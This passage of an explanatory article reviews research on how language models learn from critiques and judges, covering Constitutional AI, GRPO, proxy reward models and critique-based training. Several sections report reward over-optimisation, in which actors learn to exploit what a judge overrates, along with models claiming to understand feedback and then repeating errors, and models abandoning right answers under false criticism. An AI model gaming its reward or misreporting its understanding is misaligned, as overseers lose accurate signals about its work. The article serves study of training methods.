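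Llama 4 Scout gave a similar example on an open-ended question, where it had to find the probability that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the centre than to any corner. It assumed that these points form a smaller rectangle and answered 1/4, but the correct answer is 1/2. The critique explained why the region has a different shape. Scout acknowledged that the boundary could slant and said it had updated its approach, but then described the same rectangle and answered 1/4 again.

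A model's statement that it understands feedback is weak evidence that it will use the feedback correctly. When asked whether they understood the feedback, the models said yes more than 95% of the time, including on problems they then got wrong. They may also have had some reason to doubt the feedback, since the published prompt doesn't tell them that the critic has the answer key.

Three possible explanations found little support:

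- **Longer calculations.** Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit multiplication.
- **Familiar subjects.** Llama 3.3's accuracy on PopQA showed no consistent relation to how often people view the Wikipedia pages on a question's subject or answer.
- **Unusually hard questions.** The three Llama models mostly failed on different ones. Of 29 GPQA questions that at least one of them got wrong, only two defeated all three. On AIME it was five of 14.

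The model's confidence was a better predictor of its resistance to feedback. Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to the same question and feedback and calculated the entropy of the final answers. Feedback corrected 40 to 80% of errors where the answers varied widely, but hardly any where almost all 50 agreed. However, the model had already read the feedback when it produced these samples, so close agreement may partly measure the resistance itself. A simpler measure, the probability that the model assigned to its first answer, predicted whether that answer was right but was a poor predictor of how much feedback would help.

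Software can stop an actor from repeating wrong answers. For the two Llama 4 models, gradually raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more varied, achieved little. Accuracy rose more when the software sampled 25 answers at each attempt, discarded any already proved wrong, and chose one of the rest at random. This helped on both multiple-choice and open questions, though accuracy didn't reach the ceiling. On multiple-choice questions, the software does the elimination that the actor failed to do, so the gain there may not mean that the actor used the critique better.

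Extra attempts can also help because a model may apply feedback in one attempt and not in the next. In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 17.0% of retries after critiques from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model were right, but at least one of four retries was right for 27.6% of problems.

### What feedback adds to a second try

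In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) have the same model revise each answer twice, once with feedback and once with only a request to improve it. This separates the effect of the feedback from the effect of a second try.

They began with 500 difficult requests, mainly about code, mathematics and logic, and answers to them from OpenAI's o3. Gemini 3 Flash wrote four faulty versions of each answer, 2,000 in all. One version reversed a cause and its effect, one left out an essential detail, one swapped a name or number for another, and one inverted a condition. In one omission, a database command to delete inactive users became a command to delete all users. Gemini also wrote short replies, like those a user might type, saying what to correct.

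Another 1,000 cases came from real conversations in which users had complained about an answer. A model first removed complaints that were only matters of taste. The large actor was Gemini 3 Flash and the small one was Qwen3-8B. A stronger Gemini model judged whether each revision had dealt with the fault.

The last column below divides the gain by the percentage of faults that the model left in place without feedback.

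| Actor and faults | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Gain in points | Gain as a share of what was left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, inserted | 86.3% | 95.6% | 9.3 | 68% |
| Small, inserted | 49.2% | 80.8% | 31.6 | 62% |
| Large, real | 70% | 89% | 19 | 63% |
| Small, real | 26% | 53% | 27 | 36% |

The small model gains more points because it finds fewer faults by itself. Gemini repairs 86.3% of the inserted faults without feedback, so feedback can add at most 13.7 points. As a share of the faults each model left unrepaired without feedback, the two gain about equally on inserted faults, and the large model gains much more on real ones. Real users often say that something is wrong without saying how to correct it, and a larger model is probably better at working out the correction.

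A low starting point doesn't guarantee a large gain. In a smaller trial with inserted faults, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b improved only from 48.5% to 54.7%, although it started at about the same level as Qwen3-8B.

The figures for inserted faults are more reliable, because human annotators agreed closely with the judge on inserted faults (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but only weakly on real complaints (0.24). For the small model on inserted faults, the paper reports 42.7% and 77.9% in its text but 49.2% and 80.8% in its tables. Either pair gives almost the same share in the last column.

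The gains depended heavily on how much the feedback contained. The small model gained 31.6 points when the reply included the correction, 16.7 when it only identified the problem, and 10.3 when it only marked the answer wrong. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the critiques had to withhold the answer, which may partly explain why the actors seem to make less use of feedback.

Comparing revisions in pairs, a common way of testing them, can hide these gains. The large model repaired 205 of the inserted faults with feedback but not without it. A judge that compared the two revisions of each answer, without seeing the feedback, preferred the repaired one in 54.6% of these cases, and in 34% of the equivalent cases for real complaints. When the same judge compared o3's original answers with the damaged versions, which were otherwise almost identical, it chose the original at least 96.6% of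 the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that revisions made without feedback contained more changes of style, which seem to have made the judge less sensitive to the fault.

### Making feedback easier to use

*Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports a test much like Feedback Friction on GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models. The critic again had the solution, or the results of hidden tests, and revealed the answer in about 0.3% of cases. After several rounds of feedback, every model still got many problems wrong. GPT-5 improved more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even on applied mathematics problems where the two had started with almost the same score. These models also date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how well the latest models use feedback.

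The DeepMind researchers then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems in conversations with a critic. The model earned a reward if it reached the right answer within a fixed number of attempts. For comparison, they trained another copy in the usual way, with a single attempt at each problem. The table shows how both copies did with a critic's help on other kinds of task.

| Task | Before training | Single attempts | Conversations with a critic |
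|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Codeforces (programming) | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Linguini (language puzzles) | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |

Training the model to use criticism helped on these tasks, but training it to solve mathematics problems on its own did not. This suggests that using feedback is partly a separate skill, and that at least some of the earlier failures weren't fixed limits of the model. Before training, Gemini 2.5 Flash received two detailed corrections to its solution of a differential equation and repeated the same wrong formula both times, the second time without any reasoning.

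Developers can also change the feedback. Kim and colleagues, for example, trained a critic to give advice that its actor can follow. In *In-Place Feedback* (2025), an expert edits the faulty part of the answer directly and the model continues from the edited text, so it doesn't have to turn a comment into a correction. In tests, open models applied corrections more reliably and used fewer tokens with this method than with feedback given as an ordinary reply. But the expert has to know the correction, and a critic often doesn't.

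More detailed feedback doesn't always help. In the puzzle experiments of *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 did best, at 68%, with the most suggestive feedback and one style of prompt. But when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, its success rate fell steadily as the feedback became more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro did as well by simply continuing from its saved progress as it did with any type of feedback.

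Klissarov and colleagues warn that training a model to respond to criticism may also make it too compliant. In their setup, criticism follows only wrong answers, so the model is never trained on a case where it should keep its answer.

### Right answers abandoned after false criticism

In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), researchers told a chemistry model that its answer was wrong whether or not it was. The model could see its answer but not the reasoning behind it. It abandoned 22 to 32% of its right answers, depending on the stage of training, and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones.

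Accuracy was lower after false criticism than after a neutral request to review the same answers, so the harm comes from the criticism rather than the second look. The gap was 3.2 to 3.7 points early in training and 8.7 to 9.2 points after the last stage, which trained the model on preferences between answers. The only feedback that helped was telling the model that its answer was right, and it helped by less than a point. The researchers conclude that the model treats criticism as an instruction to change its answer, not as evidence about whether that answer is right.

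The next table applies these rates to 100 answers. It assumes that 41 are right at first, which is about the final model's accuracy after a neutral review, and that the model abandons 32% of its right answers.

| | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 28 | 13 | 41 |
| Wrong at first | 4 | 55 | 59 |
| Total | 32 | 68 | 100 |

The feedback corrects four wrong answers, but the number of right answers falls from 41 to 32 because 13 right answers become wrong. The procedure of Jiang and colleagues would miss this loss. It sends back only wrong answers, so accuracy can never fall, and it would record a rise from 41 to 45. That procedure suits a study of how actors use correct criticism, but a working system has no answer key and so can't limit feedback to the wrong answers.

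### Counting repaired and spoiled answers

Let p be the share of answers that are right at first, f the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

```
accuracy after revision  =  p + (1 − p)·f − p·s
```

Revision raises accuracy only if (1 − p)·f is greater than p·s, which means p must be below f / (f + s). With the chemistry model's rates, that limit is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.32), or about 16%. Telling this model that every answer is wrong would raise its accuracy only if fewer than about 16% of its answers were right to begin with.

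Most critics don't reject everything, so the outcome depends on both models. Imagine a strict critic that rejects 80% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones, and a cautious critic that rejects 60% and 10%. Tanveer's olympiad reviewers differed in much the same way. Suppose the actor repairs half of the wrong answers that a critic rejects and abandons a third of the right ones. For 100 answers, the results are:

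| Right at first | Critic | Repaired | Spoiled | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Strict | 16 | 8 | 68 |
| 60 | Cautious | 12 | 2 | 70 |
| 90 | Strict | 4 | 12 | 82 |
| 90 | Cautious | 3 | 3 | 90 |

The strict critic repairs more answers in both cases but is still the worse choice. It helps an actor that starts with 60 right answers and harms one that starts with 90, even though the critic and the actor's response to criticism are the same. A critic that helps early in an actor's training can therefore become harmful as the actor improves, unless the critic also raises false alarms less often.

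The table also shows when an actor should keep an answer that its critic rejects. When 90 answers are right at first, the strict critic rejects 44 answers, 36 of which are right. Even for the cautious critic, nine of the 15 rejected answers are right. An actor that knew this would treat a bare rejection as a reason to check its work and would usually keep its answer. An actor has particular reason to check when it is stronger than its critic, as in the experiments of Jin and colleagues.

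If a critique of the notebook bill identifies the mistake in step 5, the actor can check the critique by rereading the question. With only a rejection, it has to weigh how often the critic has been right against its own confidence in the answer.

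## What is lost when one model's judgement becomes another's training objective?

An actor that reads a critique can try to act on it, but during training it often receives the judge's verdict only as a number, so it can't learn anything the number leaves out. Training also makes the judge's errors matter more than they do in ordinary use, because over many thousands of answers the actor learns to produce more of whatever the judge overrates. If training goes on long enough, the score may keep rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

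### From written principles to preference labels

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an assistant to handle harmful requests without any human labels for harmful answers. The researchers started from an assistant trained only to be helpful. Instead of using such labels, they wrote 16 short principles for each of two stages of training. One principle was to prefer the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

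The first stage works entirely in text:

1. The assistant answers a request that someone wrote to provoke a harmful reply, such as a request for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi.
2. Software picks a principle at random, and the assistant criticises its own answer in the light of it.
3. The assistant rewrites the answer. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until there are four revisions.
4. A new model learns to imitate the revisions.

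In the wifi example, the assistant first recommended an app for hacking someone's wifi. It then critiqued its answer, noting that such hacking invades the person's privacy and may be illegal, and revised the answer to advise against it.

When the researchers skipped the critique step and asked for a revision directly, small models produced more harmful revisions, but the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, did about as well as before. Its critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated. The researchers kept the critiques mainly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

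In the second stage, the new model writes two answers to each request. A feedback model reads both, along with one principle, and chooses between them. The probabilities it gives to the two choices become the label for that pair. A preference model trains on 182,831 of these labels and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and learns to give any answer a single score. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to write answers that score higher.

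The label leaves out any reasoning the feedback model wrote. The preference model learns only which answer won, which is at most one bit, and how confident the choice was. Labels that kept the probabilities led to much better results than labels of 0 or 1. When the feedback model reasoned step by step first, however, it usually settled on one answer, and its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues therefore limited them to between 40% and 60%, which stopped the assistant from learning to give extreme answers. As a result, a narrow win and an overwhelming one would usually get the same 60% label.

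People judged the finished assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm, and it almost never evaded a question. But too much training led to over-optimisation, and the assistant became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful requests. When one person asked whether white people were superior to other races, the assistant answered correctly, then added several sentences of reassurance. Reassurance may well make one answer better than another, but a score can't show that it should appear only sometimes.

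In later methods, the judge uses more text. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, list several, including judges that work from detailed rubrics and reward models that reason in words before giving a score. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's judges are of this kind, but the actors they train still learn only from a number.

### Different critiques, the same reward

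*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what is lost when a critique is reduced to a number. An answer described as redundant but correct and another described as compact but full of typos might both receive a reward of 0.8. That reward doesn't show that the first answer needs cutting and the second needs proofreading.

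The loss is greater when every answer fails. Moonshot's group-based method compares each reward with the group's average. A common version, called GRPO, also divides the difference by the standard deviation to give an advantage:

```
advantage  =  (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation
```

Suppose an actor tries the notebook problem four times and makes a different mistake each time. The right answer is £50.10.

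| Mistake | Answer | Reward | Advantage | Possible critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes the price before the discount | £51.00 | 0 | 0 | "Tax £324, not £360." |
| Leaves out delivery | £48.60 | 0 | 0 | "Add £12 for delivery." |
| Taxes the delivery charge too | £50.40 | 0 | 0 | "Add delivery after the tax." |
| Divides by the number of boxes | £33.40 | 0 | 0 | "Divide by 8 classes, not 12 boxes." |

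The average reward is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the actor learns nothing from the group. (Software adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) The four critiques still differ, and each contains enough information to correct its answer. If the last attempt had been right, its advantage would have been 1.73 and the others would each have had −0.58. The actor would have learned something, but the rewards would not have distinguished the three remaining mistakes from one another.

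*RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (Singh, Sredharan and colleagues, 2026) trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 200 short programming tasks, with a group of four attempts at each. Over the whole run, 83% of attempts received no reward and 74% of groups had no usable training signal. If every task had been equally hard throughout, all four attempts would have failed in only about 47% of groups (0.83⁴), so the failures must have been concentrated in certain tasks or periods of training. The model made no visible progress for about the first 600 steps.

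Critiques can help with exactly these questions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, took a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. It still failed all four attempts at 29% of its training questions. They gave it three kinds of feedback on those questions and asked it to revise:

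| Feedback | Questions with a successful revision |
|---|---|
| "Incorrect" | 7.1% |
| "Incorrect", plus the right answer | 6.9% |
| A step-by-step critique by a model | 55.4% |

Knowing the right answer didn't help, which suggests that the model needed to know where its reasoning had gone wrong. But a step-by-step critique can also include much of the correct solution, so some of the gain may come from that rather than from locating the error.

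Their training method, Critique-GRPO, uses such revisions to restore the missing signal. When every first attempt fails, the actor revises its attempts after reading critiques of them, and software adds some of the revisions to the group. If one correct revision joins the four failed notebook calculations, the average reward becomes 0.2. Critique-GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the revision gets an advantage of +0.8 and each failure gets −0.2. Across eight reasoning tests, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored about 4.5 points higher on average with Critique-GRPO than with ordinary GRPO.

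The critic still has to suit the actor, the model it critiques. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, the small Llama model solved 36.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems after ordinary reinforcement learning. Adding critiques from a fixed model raised this to 39.6%, and training the critic together with the actor raised it to 46.6%. Both versions with critics also had a second attempt at each problem, so the fairest comparison is between them.

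### An expert, a proxy and an actor

In all these experiments, a program could check the final answer. Ye and Benton instead study tasks that only an expert can judge, and the expert has time to read only a small part of the work. The expert writes feedback on a sample of the actor's work. A cheaper model, called the proxy reward model or proxy, learns from that feedback to imitate the expert, and the actor trains against the proxy's scores.

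They tested the chain in two settings:

- **Short stories.** Qwen3-8B wrote stories of about 1,000 words on suggested topics. The expert was Claude Opus 4.1.
- **Research plans.** Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for research on AI alignment and planned the best first experiment, also in about 1,000 words. The expert was Claude Opus 4.5. The proposals came from two training programmes for researchers.

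In both settings, the proxy started as a copy of the actor. The expert wrote a detailed critique and then gave a score from 0 to 100.

To find out how much improvement was possible, Ye and Benton first trained each actor directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 graded answers. The expert's average score rose by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the plans. They stopped when the answers had become too much alike, and treated these gains as the maximum. Their measure for every other method is

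```
performance gap recovered  =  (score reached − starting score) / (maximum score − starting score)
```

An untrained proxy, given the same instructions as the expert, recovered 8% of the gap for stories (about 3 points) and 39% for plans (about 7 points). These figures overstate what the proxy could achieve alone, because the actor began to over-optimise within a few hundred steps and the experimenters used the expert to choose when to stop. Rewriting the actor's instructions in response to feedback, without changing its parameters, recovered none of the gap for stories and 25% for plans.

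One way to improve the proxy is to give it a better rubric. For the stories, the loop worked like this:

1. The current actor writes new stories, and the expert criticises and scores a sample.
2. The expert model drafts 20 rubrics. For each, it compares its own grading of ten stories with the proxy's.
3. Software tries every rubric on 800 other stories and keeps the three with which the proxy agrees best with the expert.
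4. The actor trains for 50 steps against the proxy's average score under these rubrics.
5. The expert grades 100 new stories. If its average score hasn't clearly fallen, the loop returns to step 4. Otherwise it starts again from step 1 with fresh feedback.

Writing a rubric takes only ten graded stories. Most of the expert's effort goes into choosing between rubrics and watching for over-optimisation.

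The alternative is to fine-tune the proxy to reproduce the expert's whole response, including the critique, the discussion of what score to give, and the score. Every few hundred steps, the expert grades new work from the current actor, and the proxy trains on that too. The next table shows the share of the gap each method recovered and the reduction in expert-graded samples compared with training directly on the expert's scores.

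| Proxy | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer samples | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned, less data | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned, more data | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Rubrics made a large difference for the stories but none for the plans, where the untrained proxy did just as well. Haiku 4.5 is a stronger model than Qwen3-8B and may have needed less explanation of what makes a piece of work good. In both settings, nearly all the benefit came from training the actor against the first set of rubrics.

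Showing the proxy a few complete examples of the expert's grading mostly failed, except when it got separate examples for each story prompt. That recovered about 35% but needed around 5,000 samples. Choosing examples on which the proxy was unsure, or disagreed with the expert, worked no better than choosing at random.

Fine-tuning needs far more data at the start. Training on a few examples made the Qwen proxy agree with the expert less than it had before, so even the lightest version started with 3,000 graded stories and added 1,500 per round. The heaviest started with 20,000 and added 10,000 per round.

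Fresh feedback seems to be essential. Ye and Benton tested this by taking the proxies from successive rounds and using each to train a new actor from scratch. The proxies from the second and third rounds could recover the whole gap, but the proxy from the first round, which had seen only the untrained actor's stories, could not. The later proxies had also seen more examples in total, which may account for some of the difference. But all the proxies agreed with the expert about equally well on the untrained actor's stories, and they differed only after several hundred steps of training, when the actor was writing a different kind of story.

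### Why scores alone made a weaker proxy

For the stories, Ye and Benton also trained a proxy on the expert's scores without the critiques. This proxy had as much data as the heaviest version of fine-tuning, but the actor over-optimised against it within 200 steps in every round. Each new batch of scores brought the proxy back into agreement with the expert, but the agreement quickly disappeared.

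A likely reason is that many different rules can reproduce the same scores. If the better stories in a batch happen to have longer sentences, a proxy trained only on scores may learn to reward long sentences. This works until the actor starts writing long sentences in bad stories. A critique that praises the plot and never mentions sentence length makes that mistake less likely.

The proxy trained on critiques also writes a critique of each new story before scoring it, while the scores-only proxy gives a number immediately. The scores-only proxy may be weaker because it was trained without the information in the critiques, because it doesn't reason before grading, or both. A proxy that reasons in words but learns only from scores would help separate these causes, but the experiments don't include one.

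The expert's scores added little once the critiques were available. In another version, Ye and Benton showed the proxy the expert's critique of a story and had it write its own grading. They discarded any grading that mentioned the critique and trained the proxy to produce the rest without seeing the critique. This recovered about 80% of the gap whether or not the proxy also saw the expert's score. The result is useful because human experts often find it easier to describe faults than to give consistent scores.

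Can a developer tell in advance whether a proxy is good enough? Ye and Benton compare the advantages that the proxy and the expert would give to answers to the same prompt. For a small training step of size η, they estimate that

```
change in expert's score  ≈  η · average of (expert's score × proxy's advantage)
```

If the two graders tend to prefer the same answers, the estimate is positive and the actor should improve. Their agreement was useful for choosing between similar rubrics, but it was a poor warning of over-optimisation because the estimate usually predicted improvement even while the expert's score was falling. This may be because an estimate based on small changes can't predict a sudden collapse in quality, such as when answers become incoherent or far too long. Measuring the agreement reliably also took about 1,000 expert-graded answers.

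A strong language model, Opus 4.1, stood in for the human expert throughout. Human experts are slower and probably less consistent, though Opus's scores for the same story also varied, with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. Opus's score was both the training target and the measure of success. Recovering 100% of the gap means that the stories score as high with Opus as those from a model trained directly on its scores, and people might not like them as much. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, so small differences between methods don't mean much, but the difference between 35% and 80% is large enough to take seriously.

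### Training the actor on its own guided revisions

Training a better proxy preserves more of the expert's judgement, but the actor still learns from a number. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses text critiques to train the actor. The critic is available only during training, but users later want a good answer at the first attempt.

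Song and colleagues found that rewarding the actor for both its first answer and its revision usually improved the revision much more, because the actor learned to rely on a critique that it wouldn't have later. They propose two ways to transfer the critique's content to the first answer.

In self-distillation, the actor learns to give its revised answer straight away. Let x be the task, y₀ the first answer, c the critique and y₁ the revision. The actor writes y₁ after reading x, y₀ and c, but the training step makes y₁ more probable given x alone:

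```
A(y₁)          =  r(y₁) − average reward of the group's first answers
training step  =  average of A(y₁) · ∇ log π(y₁ | x)
```

π(y₁ | x) is the probability of writing y₁ with no critique to read, and ∇ log π is the change in the parameters that would raise this probability fastest.

What the actor learns depends on which average the method subtracts from each reward. Suppose critiques lead the actor to correct all four notebook calculations, so each revision earns 1. Subtracting the revisions' own average, as GRPO would, gives 1 − 1 = 0, and the actor learns nothing from the corrections. Subtracting the average of the first answers, which were all wrong, gives 1 − 0 = 1. If each revision has a 90% chance of being right, all four would be right in about 66% of groups, and the actor would learn nothing from those groups under GRPO's version.

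The actor wrote y₁ with y₀ and the critique c in its context, but it is being trained to write y₁ from x alone. In principle, the method should also correct for this difference, and the standard way is to multiply each update by π(y₁ | x) / π(y₁ | x, y₀, c). Small differences compound because this ratio is a product over all the tokens. If each of 500 tokens is 1% more probable without the critique, the ratio is about 145. If each is 1% less probable, it is about 1/150. A few answers would then dominate training. Song and colleagues left the correction out, accepting some bias in exchange for stability, and got better results than with any version that kept it.

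The other method, feedback modelling, trains the actor to predict the critique as well as to earn rewards:

```
feedback loss  =  − Σ log π(c | x, y)
objective      =  reward over both attempts − λ · feedback loss
```

The sum runs over all the answers, and λ sets how much the prediction counts. The four failed notebook calculations have identical rewards, but each has a different critique to predict, so the actor can learn from all of them. This helps most when success is rare. Song and colleagues show that if a fraction ε of attempts succeed, reward alone needs on the order of 1/ε attempts to give a reliable signal. Their actor initially solved one of the puzzles 0.1% of the time, which would mean about 1,000 attempts. They prove that predicting critiques supplies the missing signal, but the proof applies to an idealised model early in training and assumes that the critiques cover what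 the actor needs to learn.

The actor was Llama-3.1-8B, and a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters wrote the critiques. The next table shows scores for first answers without a critique. The first five rows are percentages, and the last two are ratings out of 10. Knights and Knaves is a logic puzzle about who is lying. The mathematics results come from training on a problem set called DAPO.

| Test | Untrained | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
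|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Both methods beat GRPO on every test. The gains are largest on puzzles and stories, where the test closely resembles the training tasks, and are only a few points on competition mathematics. Rewarding both attempts usually does little to improve the first answer, but on Binary Matrix that method alone reached 95.0%.

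The content of the critiques clearly mattered. When Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, self-distillation did much worse on Knights and Knaves and MATH500. But the critic was about 30 times the size of the actor, and GRPO had no help from a larger model. A critique from a much stronger model can contain facts and methods that the actor lacks, as well as a description of the actor's mistakes, so the comparison with GRPO partly measures the value of a better-informed teacher. Methods that distil a weak critic's advice, or that reward an actor according to a weak judge's verdict on a debate, don't have this advantage.

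### A training signal for every token

Self-distillation still treats the revision as a whole and multiplies it by one number. A related method compares the actor's predictions with and without the critique at every token. Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, write the loss as

```
loss  =  Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₍before t₎)  ‖  π(· | x, c, y₍before t₎) )
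```

The actor writes an answer y. The same model then acts as the teacher by processing y again with the critique c in its context.

Suppose the actor is about to write the amount to tax in step 5 of the notebook problem. Without a critique, it gives £360 a probability of 70% and £324 a probability of 30%. After it reads that the tax applies to the discounted price, the probabilities are 10% and 90%. The KL divergence here is 0.7 · log₂(0.7/0.1) + 0.3 · log₂(0.3/0.9), or about 1.49 bits. It is close to zero in steps 1 to 4, where the critique barely changes the probabilities. The actor therefore learns to change step 5 and leave the earlier steps alone, whereas a reward of 0 for the whole answer would have applied to all eight steps.

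This works only if the teacher understands the critique. If it can't connect the criticism to the right token, its predictions may be no better than the actor's, or worse. The advantage of reading the critique also shrinks as the actor improves, and a teacher that never gets better at using critiques eventually has nothing more to teach. Li and colleagues therefore train the teacher as well, rewarding it when, after reading the critique, it gives higher probability to successful answers and lower to failed ones. This method beat both ordinary reinforcement learning and an untrained teacher on scientific reasoning and programming.

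Ordinary reinforcement learning on right and wrong answers still performed better in the end on difficult mathematics, and when training started from a model with no previous instruction training. Critique-based methods tend to collapse in these settings, and training the teacher delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. A sparse reward from a reliable checker can therefore be a better objective than a detailed one that depends on the model's own reading of a critique.

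### Training on critiques without scores

Luo and colleagues try to remove the reward altogether. They put the critique before the task and train the model to write the answer that received it. The trained model should then follow

```
π(answer | task, critique)  ∝  π_ref(answer | task) · P(critique | task, answer)
```

where π_ref is the model before training. To get a good answer, a user asks for one that would receive a good critique.

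Suppose the original model gives a concise correct answer 10% of the time, a long-winded correct one 30% of the time and a wrong one 60% of the time. A critic would call these answers "correct and concise" with probabilities of 80%, 10% and 1%. Multiplying each answer's two probabilities gives 0.08, 0.03 and 0.006. Dividing these by their total, 0.116, shows that a model asked for a "correct and concise" answer should give a concise correct one 69% of the time, a long-winded correct one 26% and a wrong one 5%. Asking for "correct but long-winded" would instead favour long-winded correct answers. A model trained on one overall score can't adjust to the request in this way.

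Luo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model first on a fixed set of answers and critiques, and then on new answers that it wrote in response to positive critiques. GPT-5-nano wrote the critiques and also gave scores, which the researchers used to train a comparison model with GRPO. Before training, the Qwen model averaged 27.0% on five sets of mathematics problems. Training on critiques raised the average to 38.7%, about the same as the 38.4% reached with GRPO.

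The model learned what the critiques meant. On MATH500, it got 68.5% right when asked for an answer that deserved praise and 17.1% when asked for one that deserved to be called incoherent. Its answers were as accurate as the GRPO model's but received lower scores from the judge, GPT-5-nano, so some of the GRPO model's extra score must have come from qualities that the judge rewarded but that didn't improve accuracy.

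Luo and colleagues still relied partly on numerical scores. To build the first training set, they chose one correct and one incorrect answer to each question. They dropped questions on which all eight attempts had failed, although a critique adds most to a reward in these cases. They also used the scores to decide which critiques counted as positive.

The stock phrases in Constitutional AI came from optimising a score, but training on written critiques without a score also led to a harmful feedback loop. When the positive critiques included praise for being concise, the model's answers became shorter, the critic praised them for it, and training on that praise made them shorter still. Training was unstable until the researchers removed all critiques that mentioned length.

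Together with those of Song and colleagues, these results suggest that training a model to predict critiques works better alongside a reward than in place of one. Luo and colleagues also trained a model only to write critiques of given answers. When the training data were GPT-5-nano's brief comments, the model's average score on the mathematics problems fell from 27.0% to 9.1%. Song and colleagues trained their actor on a similar task but kept rewarding it for solving problems.

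### Does a critique give a direction?

A score shows how good an answer is, while a critique can also indicate what to change. Zhang and colleagues illustrate how much this could matter by counting possibilities. Imagine a solution with eight steps and five options at each step, only one of which is right:

| Feedback on each attempt | Attempts needed, at most |
|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 5⁸ = 390,625 |
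| Location of the first wrong step | about 5 × 8 = 40 |
| Location and correction of the first wrong step | about 8 |

The figures assume that the critic is always right, that the actor always follows it, and that the actor would otherwise give every option equal probability. A trained model already gives more plausible options higher probability, so the real difference is much smaller.

*Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) makes a similar argument for improving a text, such as a prompt, a drawing written as code or the formula of a molecule. A model proposes a new version, and an evaluator compares it with the best version so far and explains which is better and why. The model uses all the earlier explanations when it proposes the next version, and no model's parameters change.

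The name refers to gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, which uses calculus to find the direction of fastest improvement. Lee and colleagues treat a critique as a rough indication of that direction. Their proof makes several assumptions:

- The text corresponds to a point in a continuous space, and small movements change its quality smoothly.
- Wherever quality is below the maximum, some direction leads noticeably upwards, so the search can't get stuck on a lesser peak.
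- Critiques point in the right direction on average, with a strength α, and their random error σ is at most proportional to the slope.

Under these assumptions, each round multiplies the remaining distance from the best possible quality by at most

```
1 − (μ/L) · α² / (α² + σ²)
```

where μ/L describes how evenly shaped the space is. If μ/L is 0.1 and α and σ are both 1, each round removes at least 5% of the remaining shortfall, and 90 rounds remove 99% of it. The number of features that could be changed doesn't appear in the formula. By contrast, if one only samples versions at random and keeps the best, reducing the shortfall tenfold takes about 10 times as many samples when there are two such features and 10 billion times as many when there are 20.

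Lee and colleagues present this as motivation, not a guarantee, because real texts don't form a smooth space. The comparison also favours critiques because the proof of exponential slowness covers blind sampling and exhaustive search. Reinforcement learning is neither, since it uses earlier rewards to decide which answers to make more likely. The advantage is also smaller if each critique describes only one feature. Lee and colleagues calculate that the number of critiques needed then grows in proportion to the number of features, which better describes a critic that reports one fault at a time.

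Their experiments offer more direct evidence. In one, the method designed molecules to bind to six proteins. Software simulated the binding and scored the molecules, with higher scores being better.

| Feedback | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full text | 9.91 |
| Only whether the new molecule was better | 8.17 |
| None, keeping the best of many attempts | 8.13 |
| Text belonging to other molecules | 7.81 |

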